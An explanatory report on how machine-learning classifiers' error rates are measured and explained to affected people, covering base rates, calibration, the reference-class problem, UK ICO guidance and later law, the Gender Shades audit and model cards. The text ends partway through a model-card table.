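# Explaining the Accuracy, Robustness and Reliability of Machine-Learning Classifiers to the People They Affect

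## How a classifier's errors are counted

A classifier is a computer system that assigns each case to a category. It might label a benefit claim "possible fraud" or "no concern", or a tumour "malignant" or "benign". Most classifiers in use today are built with machine learning, in which a program, rather than a person, works out the rule for separating the categories from past cases whose categories people had already recorded. Police forces, hospitals, welfare offices, employers and universities use classifiers when they decide whom to search, treat, pay, hire or accuse. All of these systems make mistakes, and many of the mistakes affect people who never chose to use the system and may not know it exists.

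An affected person is anyone a classifier helps to make a decision about. The deployer is the organisation that uses the classifier, and it is often not the developer that built it. A performance explanation tells affected people how accurate, reliable, secure and robust the system is. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines all four properties. Accuracy is the share of cases for which the system's output is correct. Reliability is how dependably the system does what its makers intended. Security is its ability to resist tampering, stay available to authorised users and keep confidential information private. Robustness is how well it keeps working in practice, including when something goes wrong or somebody attacks it.

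To compare a classifier with last year's version or decide whether it is ready to sell, a developer needs to know how accurate it is over thousands of test cases, but an affected person wants to know how likely it is to be wrong about them. The ICO recognises that people may want to know how accurate the output was "in their particular case", and concedes that a deployer may be unable to guarantee accuracy for an individual. How well a deployer can answer the affected person's question depends on which errors it counts, and out of how many people.

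### The four outcomes

A hypothetical welfare office uses a classifier to screen 100,000 applicants for fraud. One percent of them, or 1,000 people, are actually committing fraud. This share is called the base rate. The classifier gives each applicant a score, which is higher the more the application resembles past frauds, and flags everyone whose score is above a fixed value, called the threshold. Each applicant then falls into one of four boxes, which together make up a confusion matrix.

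| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 (true positives) | 200 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 (false positives) | 94,050 (true negatives) | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Most published error figures are one number from this table divided by another, and a reader needs to know which number is the denominator. Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent applicants whom the classifier flags (800 out of 1,000, or 80 percent). The false positive rate is the share of honest applicants whom it flags (4,950 out of 99,000, or 5 percent). Medical writers usually report specificity instead, which is the share of honest applicants whom it does not flag (95 percent). Positive predictive value, which computer scientists call precision, is the share of flagged applicants who are fraudulent (800 out of 5,750, or about 14 percent).

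Accuracy is the number of correct decisions, 800 plus 94,050, divided by the total number of people, which gives 94.85 percent. The office could truthfully print that figure in a leaflet, but a program that flagged nobody would score 99 percent and catch no fraud. The rarer the thing a classifier looks for, the more its accuracy depends on the many easy cases in the bottom right of the table.

ADNEX is a real model that estimates, before surgery, how likely it is that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports its results for 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At a commonly recommended threshold, ADNEX flagged 578 women as high risk, of whom 414 had cancer, and classed 316 as low risk, of whom 20 had cancer. Its accuracy was 79 percent, almost 16 points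 below that of the fraud classifier. But 72 percent of the women it flagged had a malignant tumour, whereas only 14 percent of the applicants flagged by the fraud classifier had committed fraud. The fraud classifier was therefore much less likely to be right when it flagged someone, despite its higher accuracy.

Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to mix up because both fractions have the 800 on top. Van Calster and colleagues separate them by what a person knows at the time. Sensitivity is the share of people who turned out to be fraudulent that the system flagged, but nobody knows that outcome when the decision is made. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out to be fraudulent, so it starts from the one thing a flagged applicant does know. Hearing "it catches 80 percent of fraudsters" and concluding that 80 percent of the people it catches are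 fraudsters is a mistake called the confusion of the inverse. A related slip appears in the ICO's guidance, which gives "maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives" as an example of how to measure accuracy. Precision improves when a system raises fewer false alarms for each case it catches, whereas sensitivity is the measure that tracks false negatives.

The same 4,950 mistakes can also look small or large, because they are 5 percent of honest applicants but 86 percent of flagged ones. An honest woman deciding whether to apply has a 1 in 20 chance of being flagged. Once the letter has arrived, the 86 percent figure is more relevant to her.

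Some deployers cannot fill in the whole table. If the welfare office investigates only the people the classifier flags, it will find the 800 correct flags and the 4,950 false ones, but not the 200 cases the classifier missed. It could then report the classifier's positive predictive value, but it could not estimate its sensitivity unless it also checked a random sample of the applicants who were not flagged.

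### The base rate

Why should a classifier that catches four fraudsters in five, and wrongly flags only one honest person in twenty, be wrong about most of the people it flags? There are 99 honest applicants for every fraudulent one, so a small share of the honest outnumbers a large share of the fraudulent. As a formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

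With the office's numbers, that is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.0495), or 13.9 percent. With the same classifier, 64 percent of flags would be right if 10 percent of applicants were fraudulent, and fewer than 2 percent would be right if one in a thousand were. If the developer had tested the system on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, which is a convenient way to build a test set, the measured positive predictive value would have been 94 percent. That figure would be correct for the test but useless to real applicants, because far fewer of them are fraudulent.

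Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, shows the same effect with a blood test for prostate cancer that has a sensitivity of 72 percent and a false positive rate of 7 percent. Habibzadeh assumes that 80 percent of 80-year-old men have the disease, so a positive result for a man of that age is right 97 percent of the time. For a 25-year-old, whose assumed chance of having the disease is 0.5 percent, a positive result is right less than 5 percent of the time.

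Sensitivity and the false positive rate also vary from place to place, although the arithmetic treats them as fixed properties of the test. Habibzadeh cites a review of 416 studies of diagnostic tests, in which higher disease prevalence went with more false positives among the healthy and almost no change in sensitivity. The figures also depend on who is studied and on the reference test used to establish who is really ill. A deployer therefore cannot safely combine a developer's error rates with its own base rate and publish the result, because its population may differ from the test population in other ways too (the general term is distribution shift).

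### Thresholds, ranking and calibration

All the figures so far depend on where the threshold is set. Suppose the welfare office raises it, and the classifier now flags 600 fraudulent applicants and 1,980 honest ones. Positive predictive value rises from 14 to 23 percent, and almost 3,000 fewer honest people are falsely accused, but the number of missed frauds doubles from 200 to 400. If the scores stay the same, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error risks increasing the other.

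A threshold therefore implies a judgement about how much harm each kind of error does, even if nobody intended one. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues explain that surgeons who operate extensively on every woman with an estimated risk of 10 percent or more are accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Clinicians in different countries, when asked, put reasonable thresholds between 5 and 40 percent, which means accepting from nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one to three for every two. According to the 2024 review, the threshold should come from medical reasoning, not from a search for the setting that gives the best value of a statistic. In the ovarian case, either error would harm the same woman, but in the welfare office, honest applicants bear the false alarms while the office decides how many to accept for each correct one, which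 is a reason to tell applicants that number.

Developers often prefer a measure that does not depend on any threshold. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it, the AUC, summarises the curve in one number. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX's AUC was 0.91. The AUC is useful for comparing two models on the same data, but it is a poor way to inform a flagged person because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would make a woman almost certain to have cancer appear to be at negligible risk, but it would not change the AUC.

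Calibration is how closely a classifier's scores match the actual frequency of outcomes. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, written for clinicians, gives an everyday example: among 100 women with a predicted cancer risk of 30 percent, we should expect to find 30 malignancies.

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) writes the calibration condition as P(Y = 1 | s = r) = r, meaning that a share r of the people who receive a score r turn out to have the outcome (Y = 1).

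A model can rank people well and still overestimate or underestimate their risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models that British doctors used to predict heart disease over ten years, compared on the records of 2 million patients. Their AUCs were nearly equal, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but the Framingham model overestimated risk. At the 20 percent threshold that was customary at the time, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2. ADNEX underestimated risk in the 2024 review, where the 894 women had 23 percent more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

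Calibrated scores also contain information that a flag leaves out. Two applicants on either side of the threshold may have almost the same score, yet one is investigated and the other is paid. Luck can partly determine which side a borderline applicant lands on. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* proposes measuring this by rebuilding the model many times on resampled data and counting how often a given person's classification changes. With a large development dataset, the changes were rare except among people very close to the threshold. A deployer that can tell a flagged applicant "your score was just over the line" gives them information about their own case that an overall error rate doesn't provide.

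### The same classifier, two groups

The 100,000 applicants in this example fall into two groups, one of 80,000 and one of 20,000. In both groups, the base rate is 1 percent and the classifier catches 80 percent of the fraud. Only the false positive rate differs.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraudulent and flagged | 640 | 160 | 800 |
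| Honest and flagged | 3,168 | 1,782 | 4,950 |
| False positive rate | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Positive predictive value | 17% | 8% | 14% |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 90.9% | 94.85% |

The right-hand column is unchanged, so the overall figures alone don't reveal the difference between the groups. An honest member of the smaller group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as an honest member of the larger one. The smaller group makes up a fifth of the applicants but receives 36 percent of the false accusations. The gap looks mild when measured by accuracy, which differs by only five percentage points between the groups.

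The remedy is to report error rates separately for each group, which the research literature calls "disaggregated evaluation". This needs a lot of data. A random test sample of 1,000 applicants would contain about 200 people from the smaller group, with perhaps two frauds among them, far too few to estimate sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve, and the smaller group has only 200 frauds among all 20,000 of its people. Subgroup figures also raise a question of fairness that better data cannot settle, because an imperfect classifier generally cannot equalise all its error rates across groups with different base rates.

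### Whose error rate is it?

A flagged applicant from the smaller group may ask how likely it is, as far as the classifier can show, that she is guilty. Among all flagged applicants, 14 percent had committed fraud, and among flagged members of her group, 8 percent had. If she is also self-employed, and 150 of the 500 self-employed people the classifier flagged had committed fraud, a third answer is 30 percent. All three figures are correct. The classifier is either right or wrong about her, and a rate can only describe a group in which she is counted.

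Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define the reference-class problem as arising when a person belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome is more frequent in one than in the other. Insurers regularly face this problem. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a company that asks only for a client's age bases its price on the risk of people born in the same year, which differs from the risk of men.

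The narrowest class available, self-employed members of the smaller group, may contain only a dozen flagged people, too few to give a reliable percentage. Roth and Tolbert illustrate the extreme case with a life-insurance customer called Alice. If everyone in the class must be identical to Alice, the class is empty. Some differences therefore have to be ignored, and the data alone do not determine which. Machine learning automates the grouping but still depends on that choice. In medicine, Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, found it well documented that valid methods can give the same patient very different risk estimates.

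Calibration does not solve this problem either. Hu constructs a table of people who all have a risk score of 8, with scores calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. One of them, Emily, is white, female and 20. Among white people with a score of 8, the chance of the outcome is 80 percent, and it is the same among 20-year-olds. Among women it is 67.5 percent, and among white women of 20 it is 70 percent. An office could truthfully advertise its scores as calibrated across races without having established what Emily's 8 means. It could not fix this by calibrating for every group, because one can always define a group consisting of exactly the people an imperfect classifier gets wrong, so only a perfect predictor could meet that standard.

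Behind this is an old disagreement about what probability is. *On Individual Risk* (2014) sorts the theories into "groupist" ones, which treat probability as a property of groups, and "individualist" ones, which attach it to the single case. Switching theories may not avoid the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it affect the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts as well as the frequentist one.

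The result for whole models is more hopeful. Suppose two models fit the evidence equally well but disagree about many people. Roth and Tolbert divide those people into two sets, according to which model gives them the higher risk. At least one set is large enough to check against actual outcomes, and because the two models predict different averages for it, the outcomes must contradict at least one of them. They correct that model and repeat the process. They estimate that about 34,000 cases would bring two reasonably good models within five percentage points of each other for 95 percent of people. A deployer with two conflicting models therefore has no excuse for picking one arbitrarily. The procedure improves the models, but it doesn't settle the probability for any one person.

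The choice of class matters less in practice for the flagged applicant than the philosophy might suggest. Her possible answers were 8, 14 and 30 percent, so whichever class the office prefers, most people in her position are innocent and it has no grounds for treating the flag as proof. The choice would matter a great deal if one figure were 30 percent and another 70. An office that quoted a single number without saying which people it had counted would then have left out the information she most needed to challenge it.

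## The UK guidance on what people should be told

The ICO defines accuracy, reliability, security and robustness in *What goes into an explanation?*, a chapter of a much longer guide, *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020). It wrote the guide with The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti recommended such a guide in their 2017 review of the British AI industry, and the government commissioned it in 2018. The guide draws on research that included citizens' juries, and has separate parts for compliance staff, technical teams and senior managers. It covers decisions that a machine makes alone and those that a person makes with a machine's help.

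### Six types of explanation

The performance explanation is one of six types in the guidance. The other five cover the reasons for a decision (rationale), who is accountable for it and can review it (responsibility), what data went into it (data), what the deployer did to avoid bias (fairness), and how the system may affect the person and society (impact).

A deployer does not have to give everyone all six types of explanation. The ICO's *Select priority explanations by considering the domain, use case and impact* makes rationale and responsibility priorities from the start and lets the deployer choose the others to suit the case. A luxury retailer that uses AI to sort customer complaints has much less to explain than a hospital that uses it to sort critically ill patients. The welfare office could therefore first tell a flagged applicant why the system flagged her and whom to contact, and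 give her the system's error rates later.

Each type of explanation has a process-based part and an outcome-based part. The process-based part shows that the deployer designed and ran the system responsibly, while the outcome-based part deals with the result in one person's case. This split suits rationale explanations well. The welfare office could describe how it made sure it could extract reasons from its model (process) and tell an applicant that three changes of address in a year had raised her score (outcome). The split suits performance explanations less well, because most performance figures describe thousands of cases at once.

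### What the deployer should disclose about performance

The ICO asks the deployer to describe how it measures accuracy and why it chose those measures. The deployer should also report what it did to keep the training data up to date and representative of the people the system will classify, any external validation, the overall accuracy rate in testing, and how it monitors the system afterwards. External validation means testing on data from a place or time not used in development. Deployers need to monitor the system because of concept drift, a change over time in the relationship between the information the classifier receives and the outcome it predicts. If fraudsters switch from inventing employers to inventing tenants, a classifier that learned the old pattern will miss more of them, and the test results given to the public will be out of date.

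The ICO confusingly describes external validation as a way to confirm a model's "ground truth". Ground truth usually means the recorded outcomes that testers treat as the right answers. External validation compares the model's output with such outcomes in new data, but it can't show that the outcomes are correct. If investigators in two cities both mistook honest errors for fraud, a classifier trained in one city could pass its test in the other while making the same mistake.

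The deployer should report how it measured and assured the system's reliability, along with the results of any formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a program meets its written specification. Such a proof could show that the welfare office's software calculates the score as intended, but not that a high score means fraud.

For security, the deployer should explain who can access the system, when and how, and how it protects private information. For robustness, it should explain its choice of measures and how it stress-tested the system against attacks, staff mistakes and, if the system learns by trial and error, pursuit of the wrong goal. To test for staff mistakes, the welfare office might enter some weekly incomes as monthly ones and count how many decisions change.

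Deployers can also use the performance explanation to compare their system with other systems or with human decision-makers. An applicant might find this more useful than most of the list. For example, a false positive rate of 5 percent is an improvement if the caseworkers the classifier replaced wrongly suspected 10 percent of honest applicants, but it is worse than before if they suspected only 2 percent.

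In the outcome-based half, the ICO wants the system's interface to include the results of external validation and of cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. The deployer may add the confusion matrix, the receiver operating characteristic curve or the AUC, with an accessible explanation of what they mean, and should show how uncertain the results are. Showing the uncertainty is valuable because it depends on how many cases were tested. If the welfare office had measured its sensitivity of 80 percent on 1,000 known frauds, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 77 to 82 percent. With only 20 known frauds, it would run from about 58 to 92 percent. Simple graphs and diagrams may help to convey such information, according to the ICO's *Consider how to build and present your explanation*.

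These figures are outcome-based only in the sense that the deployer presents them alongside an outcome, since every applicant would see the same confusion matrix. The assurance that the system "operated reliably, securely, and robustly" in her case does concern the individual. The ICO expects deployers to be able to give this assurance, but the welfare office could tell all 4,950 honest people it flagged that nobody had tampered with the software and that it had run as its makers intended. Robustness is harder to promise because the ICO's definition includes working "accurately in practice", so an office that promises it in a single case comes close to promising accuracy, which it cannot guarantee. The ICO does not suggest alternatives to such a guarantee, such as telling the person how close their score was to the threshold.

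### The cancer example

In the ICO's *Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis*, an imaginary hospital uses a neural network to look for tumours in MRI scans. The network estimates the probability that part of a scan is cancerous, and additional software highlights the regions that led to the result. The hospital trains its staff to read confusion matrices, confidence intervals and error bars. A radiologist passes the result to the oncologist and the other doctors, along with details of the system's performance. They show the patient the highlighted scan and tell her how confident they are in the result, given the system's performance and the other clinical evidence.

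The hospital gives patients this information in two layers. A clinician delivers the first layer, which includes the performance explanation, face to face and provides a copy on paper or by email. The second layer, which includes the fairness explanation, comes on paper, by email or through an app. The ICO puts fairness in the second layer because the data are probably biophysical rather than social or demographic, so fairness problems will mainly concern who is represented in the data and how they were selected. But a purely biological test can still perform very differently for different people, as the prostate blood test does for men of 25 and men of 80.

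A bigger weakness is that the example contains no error figures. A hospital can learn from it that patients should be told about accuracy, but won't find a sentence to copy. Based on the ADNEX results, such a sentence might read, "Of every 100 women this model classes as high risk, about 72 have a malignant tumour, and of every 100 it classes as low risk, about 6 do." A hospital would need figures for patients like its own.

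There is a case for the ICO's approach, since a woman who has just heard she may have cancer might prefer her doctor's overall judgement to a table, and the doctor has evidence that the model lacks. The highlighted scan is a poorer substitute for an error rate than the doctor's judgement. It shows which region led to the prediction, but the highlighting can be just as clear when the prediction is a false alarm.

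### Reassurance and challenge

The ICO says the performance explanation should reassure people that a system is safe and reliable, let those with technical knowledge judge whether it is suitable, and help people decide whether to contest a decision. One explanation may not serve all three purposes. In its letter to flagged applicants, the welfare office could truthfully write "Our system is right about 95 percent of applications", which is reassuring. It could also truthfully write "Of every 100 people who receive this letter, 86 have not committed fraud", which would probably persuade many more of them to object. The ICO does not say which purpose should come first, so the choice is left to the office, which also has to handle the objections.

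One of the guide's general principles helps a little. Leslie and Briggs (2021), in a training workbook also called *Explaining decisions made with AI*, ask deployers for an explanation that is both truthful and meaningful. The 95 percent figure is truthful, but it means little to a flagged applicant when a program that flagged nobody would score 99 percent. But deployers have to work this out themselves, and the ICO's error about precision could mislead them. A cancer clinic that raised its threshold to maximise precision, hoping to reduce false negatives, would probably miss more tumours. The ICO has since added a notice about the 2025 data legislation to the top of the page but has not corrected the error.

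### Error rates for subgroups

In its guidance on performance, the ICO asks for the system's overall accuracy rate and for training data that reflect the people the system will be used on. It covers subgroups mainly under fairness, where it asks deployers to state their definition of fairness, which may involve how they distribute accuracy or precision among subgroups. A deployer that follows this division could give everybody the overall figure and put the subgroup figures in a second layer of the explanation. An honest applicant from the smaller group would then read that the system wrongly flags 5 percent of honest people, and would have to open the second layer to learn that the rate for her own group is 9 percent.

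Two of the ways the ICO suggests to demonstrate fairness might not reveal whether a classifier makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than others. One is to show that protected characteristics, such as ethnicity, played no part in the results. The other is to check whether someone similar, but of a different ethnicity or gender, would have received the same decision. A classifier with no access to ethnicity would give the same answer if only that detail changed. But it could still wrongly flag honest members of one ethnic group twice as often as everyone else, for example because more of them have irregular incomes and the classifier has learned to associate irregular incomes with fraud.

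The full guide is better on this point than the chapter alone suggests. In the part for senior managers, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute suggest that deployers document group-specific error rates "if relevant", and what they did to correct any serious imbalance, as material for both the fairness and the performance explanation. They also suggest documenting how the system will show staff its error rates, including those for subgroups "if appropriate". The deployer decides whether either condition applies, and the second suggestion concerns only what staff see on a screen and includes no instruction to pass the figures on.

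### The law after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

*Explaining AI in practice*, the guide by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, has never been binding. Its technical part opens with a statement that it sets out good practice and is not a statutory code under the Data Protection Act 2018. The legal duties come from data protection law itself, which in 2020 already gave people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. For decisions in which a person played a meaningful part, the guide relied on the general principles of fairness, transparency and accountability. It did not identify any provision that specifically required an error rate.

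The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, changed the rules on automated decisions. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the Act replaced Article 22 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation, a general prohibition with narrow exceptions, with Articles 22A to 22D, a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. The ICO describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Whether people have the information to challenge a decision matters more when the law relies on them to do so.

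Article 22C requires a deployer to tell people about the decisions it has made about them, and to let them put their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's draft chapter on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), sets out what the information should include, such as which factors contributed to the decision, whether the deployer used profiling, and whether another organisation's data influenced the outcome. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system found. Another ICO draft chapter, *What rights do people have?* (2026), warns deployers against overly technical explanations.

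Neither chapter lists an error rate among the things people should be told. The loan applicant could correct a mistake in her credit file, but if the file was accurate and the system still misjudged her, she could not find out how often such errors happen. The ICO does expect deployers to monitor how often human reviewers change decisions after a challenge, because frequent changes may indicate poor performance. Deployers will therefore have at least one figure that applicants would like to see, but it is not an error rate, because the people who challenge decisions are not a random sample of those who receive them.

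The new articles also have a narrower scope than the 2020 guide. They apply only to significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement, and separate rules cover law enforcement, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). If a caseworker properly considers each flag before the welfare office acts on it, the guide still applies but the articles don't.

The new guidance was not final by late 2026. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May, according to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, and the ICO intends to use the guidance as a basis for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described work on both the guidance and the code as forthcoming. The future of the 2020 guide is less clear. After the Act became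 law, the front page of the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* carried a notice that the guide was under review. But the ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in development that predates the consultation, includes the update on automated decisions and not the guide.

### Evidence of use

There is little evidence that organisations have followed the guide. *Reflecting on the first year* (Hackston, 2021) describes the ICO's consultation with 56 organisations that used personal data and AI to make decisions about their customers. They found the guide useful but long, and thought some of it suited large organisations better than small firms. They also wanted case studies, which the ICO promised to add. Hackston, an ICO policy officer, concluded from their opinions that the guide was having a material impact on these organisations. The ICO did not compare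 the explanations customers received with what the guide recommends.

At least one organisation has acted on the guide. *Developing an explainability statement for an AI-enabled medical symptom checker* describes how the consultancy Best Practice AI worked with a digital healthcare company and lawyers on a non-technical document about the company's product. The document explains why the company uses AI, how it designed the system, what data it used and how it manages bias, so it is mainly a process-based explanation.

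Under a separate government scheme, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), public bodies publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that interacts directly with the public. The government announced in February 2024 that it would require central departments to publish these records. Other public bodies are only encouraged to do so. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* allows a plan to publish instead of a finished record, even for bodies with a duty to publish.

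Each record has two tiers. Tier 1, for the general public, contains the tool's name, a short description, a web address and a contact email. More detailed information, which would include error rates, belongs in Tier 2, whose expected readers are journalists, civil society groups and other public bodies. In the model answer for Tier 1, a fictional council uses an algorithm to allocate school places, which it built partly to reduce the errors that the old manual process sometimes produced. A parent could not learn from this answer how often the new tool makes mistakes.

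Public bodies may withhold details that would help people cheat a system, and such cheating is a reasonable concern in fraud detection. But it is a weak reason to withhold a false positive rate, because knowing that a classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of honest applicants would not help a fraudster avoid detection. A more basic limitation for affected people is that the records describe tools rather than individual decisions. A flagged applicant can look up the record only if she knows or guesses that the office used the tool.

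Police forces have made little use of the scheme. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to a freedom-of-information request lists only two records from policing, neither about facial recognition. One, *Hampshire and Thames Valley Police DARAT*, describes a tool for identifying domestic-violence perpetrators who pose a serial risk to victims. The other covers West Midlands Police's exploratory analysis of sexual convictions.

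## Gender Shades and the model card

The UK guide lets each deployer decide whether error rates for separate groups are relevant. The expectation that machine-learning developers report these rates spread after an audit of three commercial products. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a photographed face male or female. The companies sold it to other developers as one feature of larger face-analysis services. None of them documented how well the feature did on existing tests, and Microsoft warned that its algorithms "may not always be 100% precise".

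The existing tests would have revealed little about a classifier's accuracy on darker-skinned women. IJB-A, a US government collection of 500 people's faces, included about 22 darker-skinned women. A classifier that got a third of those women wrong and everyone else right would have been more than 98 percent accurate overall.

### The 2018 audit

Buolamwini and Gebru built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations towards either end of the range of skin colour. Three annotators, including the two researchers, labelled each person's gender (from names, titles and appearance) and skin type. They rated skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer, and a dermatological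 surgeon made the final decision. Ratings from a photograph can easily be one point out, so the researchers merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker". They preferred skin type to race because people of one race vary widely in colour and racial categories differ between countries.

They ran the three classifiers in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

| | People (approx.) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
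|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women were 21 percent of the test set and accounted for between 61 and 72 percent of the errors. Breaking the results down by gender alone, or by skin type alone, would have hidden much of this disparity. IBM's error rate was 20.3 percent for all women and 22.4 percent for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women.

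"Gender Shades" mislabels these figures. It defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make it the share of mistakes among faces that the classifier *labelled* female. Microsoft's classifier labelled no South African man as female, so all its "female" labels in that country were correct and their positive predictive value was 100 percent. For darker-skinned South African women, the paper gives 100 percent as the true positive rate (another name for sensitivity) and 76.2 percent as the positive predictive value, so it has swapped the two names. The error rates in the table are the share of each group that the classifier misclassified. IBM's software, for example, misclassified about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women as men.

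Differences in picture quality could have contributed to the errors. Nearly all the lighter-skinned people came from Europe, whose parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits, so the effects of skin type and picture quality were hard to separate. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, whose parliament had consistent portraits and members of every skin type, and found much the same pattern. They did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, because darker skin may go along with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data.

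### What the companies did

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's was therefore at most about 3 percent. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported that IBM's software now classified 83.5 percent of these women correctly, which means it still misclassified about one in six. Amazon and Kairos, a smaller firm, were not covered by the first audit and did worse, with error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4 percent and 22.5 percent respectively.

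This comparison suggests that publicly naming a company leads it to improve its product, but it is not a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so their products might also have been improving. Both audits used the same parliamentarians, so they don't show how much the new versions had improved on less formal photographs.

Amazon disputed the findings. AWS, its cloud-computing business, replied that a single accuracy figure means little unless one knows what the system is predicting, how confident it is and what the customer will do with the answer. An Amazon executive, quoted by VentureBeat, reported no false matches in a test at the recommended confidence threshold of 99 percent. But that test measured face matching, the task behind police face search, while the audit measured gender labeling. Amazon's point about confidence is better. ITIF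 (2019), a technology-policy think tank, also called the audit misleading because it counted low-confidence and high-confidence errors alike. Excluding low-confidence predictions can matter a great deal. IBM's own replication gave an error rate of about 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, because IBM counted only predictions made with more than 99 percent confidence.

Throwing out uncertain predictions affects some groups more than others. In 2017 IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from roughly 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so a high cut-off would have left more of those women without a label. A company that reports errors above a threshold should also report how many people in each group fell below it. Microsoft and Face++ gave customers no confidence score in 2017, so those customers could not have applied a cut-off.

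Two of the three original companies later withdrew the feature. IBM left the facial-recognition market in 2020. Microsoft stopped offering gender, age and emotion labels to new customers in June 2022 and gave existing ones a year to stop using them. It said such labels could expose people to stereotyping or unfair denial of services, which is a risk even when the labels are accurate. Amazon has kept its gender label, which appears in the example output in AWS documentation. In guidance copied on MetaCPAN, a site for programmers, Amazon advises against using the label for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services.

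### The model card

An audit by outsiders comes after the product is on sale. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers publish the same kind of figures themselves, in a one- or two-page document accompanying each model. Gebru and Raji were among the nine authors, eight of whom gave Google addresses. The proposal had a precedent in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration had required drug companies since 1998 to break down trial results by age, race and gender.

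Mitchell and colleagues filled in the nine sections of a model card for a classifier that predicts whether a person in a photograph is smiling.

| Section | What belongs there | The smiling detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model | Google and University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, a neural network |
| Intended use | Purposes, users, unsuitable uses | Cartoon smiles, descriptions for blind people; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
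| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lighting and humidity; tests cover only gender and age |
| Metrics | Error measures, threshold, uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | The test set and the reason for choosing it | Part of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same for training, as far as the developer can disclose it | Another part of CelebA |
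| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | Errors by gender, by age and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps to reduce harm | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps and further tests needed | No results for race or skin type; only two genders |

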